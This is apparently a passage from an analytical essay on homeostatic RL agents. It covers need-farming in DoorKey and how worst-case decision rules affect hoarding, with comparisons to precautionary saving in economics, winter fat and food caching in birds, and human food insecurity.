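Farming relieves only the need to grasp. In agents trained at a growth of 1/20, that need averaged between 0.10 and 0.33, while the need to explore averaged above 0.90 and the need to open was at its maximum of 1. Over a run, the agents' drive rose by 1.27 to 1.54 points, from 0.75 to between 2.0 and 2.3 out of a maximum of 3.

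The rule did not favour this. Under a sum of squares, operating a door when the need to open is at 1 earns nearly 1, whereas picking up the key when the need to grasp is at 0.2 earns about 0.04. On the 200 layouts, no farming agent did better than the best solution. But a need at its ceiling can't rise further, so ignoring it for another step adds no loss. The reward still varies mainly with the grasping need, and the learner gets no further signal from the other two needs until it happens to relieve them.

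Metoyer only partly explained the farming. One idea was that agents settle into farming before they discover the goal, but starting them in the goal room early in training did not help, and 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this change. Switching normalisation off ended the farming, but without normalisation, agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early on but almost always stopped later, so the problem depends on the puzzle as well as the reward.

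A ceiling on the needs would matter even more beside a task that gives reward indefinitely. With Metoyer's drive, meeting all three needs earns only 3 points more in total than leaving them at their ceilings forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, a task that gives slightly more than 0.03 points per step is worth more than that, so even an optimal agent would give up all three needs if they interfered with the task. Dividing the reward for relief by $1-\gamma$ raises the break-even task reward to 3 points per step. A small extra penalty at every step, based on the level of the drive, would also give the learner a signal from a need stuck at its ceiling, provided the agent can't escape the penalty by ending the run.

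## Do worst-case rules make agents hoard?

Uncertainty makes bounded needs harder to distinguish from open-ended objectives. An agent needs only a limited amount of food today, but if it might face any number of failed hunts, more food is always useful. It can build a buffer, a reserve beyond its current needs in case of future shortage.

Worst-case rules lead to very different reserves, depending on whether "worst case" refers to needs or outcomes. An agent can guard against either one without the other. A maximin agent prioritizes its worst-served need, even when it knows exactly what will happen. A cautious agent prepares for the worst outcome, even when it has only one quantity to regulate.

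### One reserve under several rules

Suppose each of an agent's needs has a 10% chance of losing 4 units overnight, independently of the others. In the evening, the agent can raise every need $x$ units above its set point. By morning, a need that lost nothing is $x$ units too high, and a need that lost 4 units is $4-x$ units too low.

Under summed squares, the average penalty for one need is

$$0.9\,x^2+0.1\,(4-x)^2$$

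This is smallest at $x=0.4$. The needs enter the sum separately, so the best reserve is 0.4 however many there are.

An agent that minimises the average size of its largest deviation has to consider all the needs together. With $N$ needs, the chance that none of them takes a loss is $0.9^N$. The largest deviation is then $x$, and otherwise it is $4-x$, as long as $x$ is at most 2. The average is

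$$0.9^N x+(1-0.9^N)(4-x)$$

This is a straight line in $x$, so the best reserve is at one end of the range. It is 0 if a night without losses is more likely than not, and 2 otherwise. The chance of a night without losses is 53% with six needs and 48% with seven, so the best reserve jumps from 0 to 2 when the seventh need is added. With a reserve above 2, the excess becomes the largest deviation on almost every night.

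An agent that guards against the worst event ignores the probabilities. It minimizes the larger of $x$ and $4-x$, so it would choose $x=2$ even with a single need and even if the chance of a loss were one in a million.

| Rule | 1 need | 6 needs | 7 or more needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed squares | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest of the average deviations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the largest deviation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
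| Worst event | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second row applies maximin after averaging. Each need's average deviation is $0.4+0.8x$, which is lowest with no reserve. So maximin does not lead to a reserve by itself, but it does when the agent applies it to each outcome before averaging and has enough needs that something usually goes wrong.

The jump makes that version of the rule sensitive to small errors in the estimated risk. With seven needs, an agent that estimates the risk at 9% holds nothing, while one that estimates it at 10% holds 2 units of everything. The larger reserve also leaves all seven needs 2 units off target every morning, for a sum of squares of 28. A reserve of 0.4 units would give an average sum of squares of 10.1.

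Other powers of the deviation give reserves in between. Summing fourth powers gives a reserve of 1.30, and higher powers approach 2. The Keramati–Gutkin drive with $n=4$ and $m=2$ gives 0.4 for a single need, because the square root turns the fourth power into a square. With many needs, the reserve approaches 1.30 because the sum under the root hardly varies from night to night.

### Precautionary saving

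The reserve of 0.4 under summed squares equals the average loss from a 10% chance of losing 4 units. As with the shelter that was too hot or too cold, the average squared deviation is the square of the average deviation plus the variance. The agent can't change the variance, so it sets $x$ to the average loss. It would hold the same reserve for a certain loss of 0.4 or a 1% chance of losing 40, because under a quadratic penalty this uncertainty raises the expected penalty without changing the best reserve.

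With summed exponentials, the rule behind soft maximin, the best reserve is $2-\ln 3$, or 0.90. A certain loss of 0.4 would call for a reserve of 0.4, so the other 0.5 is due to uncertainty alone. The reserve also depends on the units. If the agent first multiplies its deviations by $k$, the best reserve becomes $2-(\ln 3)/k$, which approaches 2 as $k$ grows. For $k$ below about 0.55, the best reserve is zero.

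Economists call this extra reserve precautionary saving. Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that disliking risk isn't enough to make a person save more when future income becomes less certain. The value of one more unit of money must also fall more and more slowly as the person gets richer, which means the third derivative of the utility function $u$ must be positive. In 1990 Miles Kimball named this property prudence and measured its strength by the ratio $-u'''/u''$.

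Suppose a household earns 10 this year and either 6 or 14 next year, with equal probability, and faces no interest or impatience. If its utility is quadratic, the marginal value of spending falls linearly as spending rises. Compared with this year, a saved unit is worth more in the bad year and less in the good year by the same amount, so the household saves nothing. If its utility is $-e^{-c}$, where $c$ is what it spends in a year, the gain in the bad year is far larger than the loss in the good one, and it saves 1.65. With a tenth of the prudence, $-e^{-0.1c}$, it saves 0.39.

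A set point changes this result. Suppose a need might gain or lose 4 units overnight with equal probability. An agent that penalises excess and shortage equally should hold no reserve, whether its penalty is quadratic or exponential, because a reserve adds at least as much penalty after a gain as it removes after a loss. The exponential agent in the overnight example prepares only because its risk is lopsided. The household saves even against a balanced risk because having extra money carries no penalty.

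Exponentials also give a smooth path from averages to worst events. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, study households that value an uncertain future $X$ at

$$-\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma X}\big]$$

This is close to the average when $\gamma$ is near zero and approaches the worst outcome as $\gamma$ grows. Ma and colleagues prove that saving rises with $\gamma$ when each year's income is independent of the last, except that it may stay at zero for a household too poor to save.

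When income is persistent, a more cautious household can save less. In one of their examples, a household faces a middle year that is equally likely to be poor or good. Its final income is 1 or 9 after a poor year and 1 or 81 after a good year, with a one-quarter chance of 1 in either case. At $\gamma=0.69$ the household acts as if the poor year had a 64% chance, and saves. At $\gamma=1.10$ it acts as if the chance were 62%, just below the 62.5% at which saving becomes worthwhile, and saves nothing.

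The more cautious household gives more weight to the bad ending, which is the same after either middle year. The good year therefore looks less good, and protecting against the poor one seems less urgent. By the same formulas, the household also saves nothing at $\gamma=0$ but saves again at $\gamma=2$. Ma and colleagues show that this happens only at intermediate levels of caution, since saving rises as expected whenever one of the two levels being compared is low enough or high enough.

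### Reserves inside and outside the regulated variable

In the overnight example, the agent stores its reserve in the need itself, as an animal does when it puts on fat. The set point then limits hoarding, because every unit of reserve is also a unit of deviation. An agent with equal penalties on both sides never holds more than half of the largest possible loss, even if it guards against the worst event. If the penalty is four times the square of a shortage but only the square of an excess, the best reserve rises from 0.4 to 1.23 if the agent minimizes the average penalty, and from 2 to 2.67 if it minimizes the worst-case penalty. Both reserves are still well below the largest possible loss of 4.

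An external store, such as a pile of nuts, a spare battery or money, leaves the need at its set point until the agent uses the store. If storage is free, storing at least 4 units for each need is optimal under every rule in the table, because the store does no harm on a quiet night. Even an agent with well-designed needs can then hoard, since nothing in its objective penalises the size of the store.

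The difference between rules reappears when losses can recur. Suppose a need has an independent 10% chance of losing 4 units each month for a year, and the agent can't restock in between. A store of 16 units covers every loss in 99.6% of years. An agent that prepares for the worst case stores 48 units, enough for a loss every month, which has a probability of one in a trillion. Its target grows by 4 units for each month added to the period.

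However, guarding against the worst event does not always produce a hoard. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2014) considers a person who wants to avoid running out of money before death and doesn't trust any estimate of how investments will perform. If the person allows for arbitrarily bad returns, the best strategy is never to invest. Spending then steadily drains the person's wealth, and they avoid ruin only if they die before it runs out. The same reasoning can discourage storing. If the worst event includes the theft of the whole store, a bigger store doesn't improve the worst outcome.

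Experiments with homeostatic agents reveal little about hoarding because the agents, like those of Dulberg and colleagues, face no random losses to prepare for. The agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* learned to keep two resources near their set points however long it ran, but this tests regulation rather than saving. A better test would include random losses and a store that the agent could fill to any level. For now, the best evidence on how regulated systems build reserves comes from animals.

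### Winter fat in small birds

A small bird in winter needs fat to survive long nights and days without food, but fat makes it slower to escape from hawks. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, treated body mass as a compromise between the risks of starvation and predation. His simulations predicted that birds should be heavier when food shortages are more frequent or longer, and lighter when predators are more common. This compromise explains why wintering birds carry less fat than they could.

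A simple formula shows how the compromise works. Suppose a bird with a reserve of $R$ units starves with probability $e^{-R}$ and falls to a predator with probability $0.01R$. For small risks, its total chance of dying is roughly the sum,

$$e^{-R}+0.01R,$$

which is smallest at $R=\ln 100$, about 4.6. The bird then has a 1% chance of starving and a 4.6% chance of being eaten. It should therefore face much more danger from predators than from hunger, because the last bits of fat remove a risk of starvation that is falling steeply. If predators become twice as dangerous, the best reserve drops to 3.9.

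A maximin rule, which minimises the larger of the two risks, would make this bird leaner. It equalises the risks at about 3.4% each, with a reserve of 3.4 and a total risk of 6.8% instead of 5.6%. A worst-case rule can therefore reduce a reserve as well as increase it, depending on what it compares.

Field evidence supports the role of predators. The body mass of great tits in Britain changed after 1950 as sparrowhawk numbers changed. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins attribute this to individual birds adjusting their mass, and rule out hawks eating the heavier birds as the cause. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* describes declines in midwinter fat among shorebirds and forest birds, which researchers have linked to the recovery of birds of prey after the ban on the pesticide DDT.

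Experiments show that uncertainty about food can raise body mass. *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2016) describes one in which greenfinches received the same total amount of food either freely or at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reviews experiments in which starlings gained about 3% in weight after their access to food became unreliable, although they ate about 13% less. They probably saved energy elsewhere. In a 19-week experiment, starlings with unpredictable food grew fatter but regrew feathers more slowly and showed faster shortening of their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. The birds appear to have built up fat by neglecting the maintenance of their bodies.

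Zebra finches show no such effect. Starlings gained weight when researchers unpredictably cut their feeding time by 29%, but lost weight when the cut was 40%. It is unclear whether the birds respond to uncertainty or only to gaps between meals. In one experiment, they gained as much weight when food disappeared for four hours at the same time every day as when the time varied, though they may not have learned the schedule.

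### Fat or caches

Some birds, including many tits and chickadees, also hide food. Pravosudov and Lucas (2001), in *A dynamic model of short-term energy management*, calculated the best behaviour for a small bird that can rest, eat, hide food or retrieve it in each 20-minute period of a winter day. They compared this bird with one that can't hide food, and varied how much the returns from foraging fluctuated around a fixed average.

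| Variance of foraging returns | Hidden items at midday | Deaths per 10,000 birds per day, hiding food | Deaths per 10,000 birds per day, not hiding food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| 0.004 | 9.9 | 6.64 | 6.77 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 7.07 | 8.08 |
| 0.02 | 47 | 7.38 | 9.75 |

With no uncertainty, the bird hides almost no food. As uncertainty grows, birds carry more fat whether or not they can hide food, but the increase is much larger in those that can't. Hidden food therefore replaces part of the fat reserve, and it is safer than fat because it doesn't slow the bird down.

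The hoard also stays finite, though nothing in the model gives it a set point. The model capped the hoard at 300 items, and raising the cap to 400 made no difference. Hidden food is lost to theft and forgetting, and a foraging bird is exposed to predators. In the standard case, half of the hidden food is gone after 20 days. If half disappears within 2.5 days, the bird should hide nothing and carry almost a gram more fat.

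Scarcity can produce much larger stores. When average returns fell by about a tenth, the best number of hidden items tripled to 93, worth more fat than a bird could carry in the model. When returns fell by about a quarter, nearly a fifth of the birds died each day. The best number dropped to 11 because the birds had little food to spare for hoarding, even though they needed stores most.

The models also differ on food supply. Lima's predicts that birds should be heavier when food is abundant, whereas Pravosudov and Lucas mostly find larger reserves when it is scarcer. Earlier models predicted that birds with caches would stay lean in the morning and fatten late in the day, but field data show the opposite. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, could reproduce the observed pattern only by assuming that small amounts of fat don't increase the danger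 from predators. Pravosudov and Lucas obtained steady fattening from the morning onwards without that assumption, by making foraging returns vary.

### Food insecurity and human body weight

Nettle and colleagues extend the argument to humans with their insurance hypothesis, which holds that people have inherited mechanisms that store more fat when access to food seems uncertain. They illustrate it with an animal that uses one unit of energy per period and finds food with probability $p$. Its chance of starving is zero with 2 units in reserve, 50% with 1 unit, and 100% with none. Each extra unit of weight adds one percentage point to its risk of dying from other causes.

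The best policy is to eat up to a target and then hold it there. The target is 2 units if food is certain, 4 at $p=0.8$ and 7 at $p=0.4$. At $p=0.4$ the animal can go five periods without food before it risks starving. Its behaviour looks like ordinary homeostasis with a set point that changes with the environment. Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) reached the same conclusion with a model of an animal that switches between safe and dangerous activities, and write that animals should have variable "set points". The animal in these models weighs each risk by its probability, so its buffer is large but limited. A rule that guarded against the worst event would give it no target, since no finite reserve can outlast an endless run of failures to find food.

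In humans, Nettle and colleagues combined 301 associations from 125 papers that compared body weight with answers to questionnaires about food insecurity, such as whether people worried that food would run out. Food-insecure people had 21% higher odds of high body weight (95% confidence interval 14 to 29%). In high-income countries, the odds were about 50% higher for food-insecure women but 3% higher for food-insecure men, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. There was no overall association in low- and middle-income countries.

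Several problems weaken the case. The distribution of results suggested publication bias toward positive findings, and correcting for it cut the overall increase in odds to about 13%. Most of the data came from the United States. Poverty could cause both food insecurity and obesity, although studies that controlled for income and similar factors found only slightly weaker associations. Bateson and Pepper point out that no experiment has yet manipulated all the components of food insecurity in humans, so direct evidence that it causes weight gain is lacking.

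The lack of an effect in men is the hardest result to explain. Nettle and colleagues can reproduce it by assuming that extra weight was a greater disadvantage for men in the evolutionary past, perhaps because they travelled further and fought more. But under that assumption men should be extremely lean everywhere, whereas their weight has risen as steeply as women's in recent decades. They conclude that food insecurity can be only one of several causes of obesity.

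They have a better explanation for poorer countries. If food contains little energy, people can't rebuild their reserves between shortages, even when they should. In the model, $p$ explains 77% of the variation in reserves when food is rich in energy and only 20% when it isn't. Two more recent studies complicate the pattern. *Long-term effect of food insecurity on body weight gain and metabolic risk* followed a poor Brazilian population for 11 years and found that long-term food insecurity was associated with higher weight in adults under 60. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* (2026) found a higher risk of obesity among people with severe food insecurity in Turkey and no difference between the sexes.

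If the hypothesis is right, the same rule for setting buffers could produce sensible reserves when food was hard to store as fat and harmful ones once rich food became cheap.

### Limiting the store

A designer can give the store its own set point, so that the agent treats a surplus as a deviation. The right set point depends on the environment. In Nettle and colleagues' model, an animal that kept the 2-unit target suited to a guaranteed food supply would face a 30% chance of starving per period at $p=0.4$. Limiting one store may also shift the hoarding to another, for example from money to goods. Under maximin, the store can take priority over the needs it is meant to protect. An agent that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of its storage target would keep filling the store while it went hungry, so the store needs either a wide tolerance or a lower priority.

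Storage costs are a more flexible remedy, since they let the agent weigh the size of the store against the risk. Return to the need that loses 4 units with probability 0.1, and let the agent keep $y$ units outside it, at a penalty of $c$ per unit. If it minimises the average of the squared shortage plus the storage penalty, it stores

$$y=4-5c$$

An agent that prepares for the worst event treats the loss as certain and stores $4-c/2$. At $c=0.4$, it stores 3.8 units, while the agent that uses probabilities stores 2. Bringing the worst-case agent down to 2 units takes a penalty of 4, ten times as high, because the true risk is one in ten. For a one-in-a-million risk, the factor would be a million. A penalty tuned for an agent that uses probabilities will therefore barely restrain one that ignores them.

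Agents can also pool their risks. *Exponential utility with non-negative consumption* (2011) notes that one wouldn't expect precautionary saving in complete markets, where people can insure against every risk. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of losing 4 units each night. Storing separately, they would need 40 units in total to cover themselves fully. A common store of 12 units would cover all their losses on 98.7% of nights.

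Pooling requires a store that everyone can use and losses that are independent. Money can buy either food or water, but one animal's fat can't relieve another's hunger. If a single drought strikes all ten agents at once, the 12 units cover only three of them. An agent that guards against the worst event gains nothing from pooling even when losses are independent, because in that event all ten agents still lose at once and the common store must hold 40 units.
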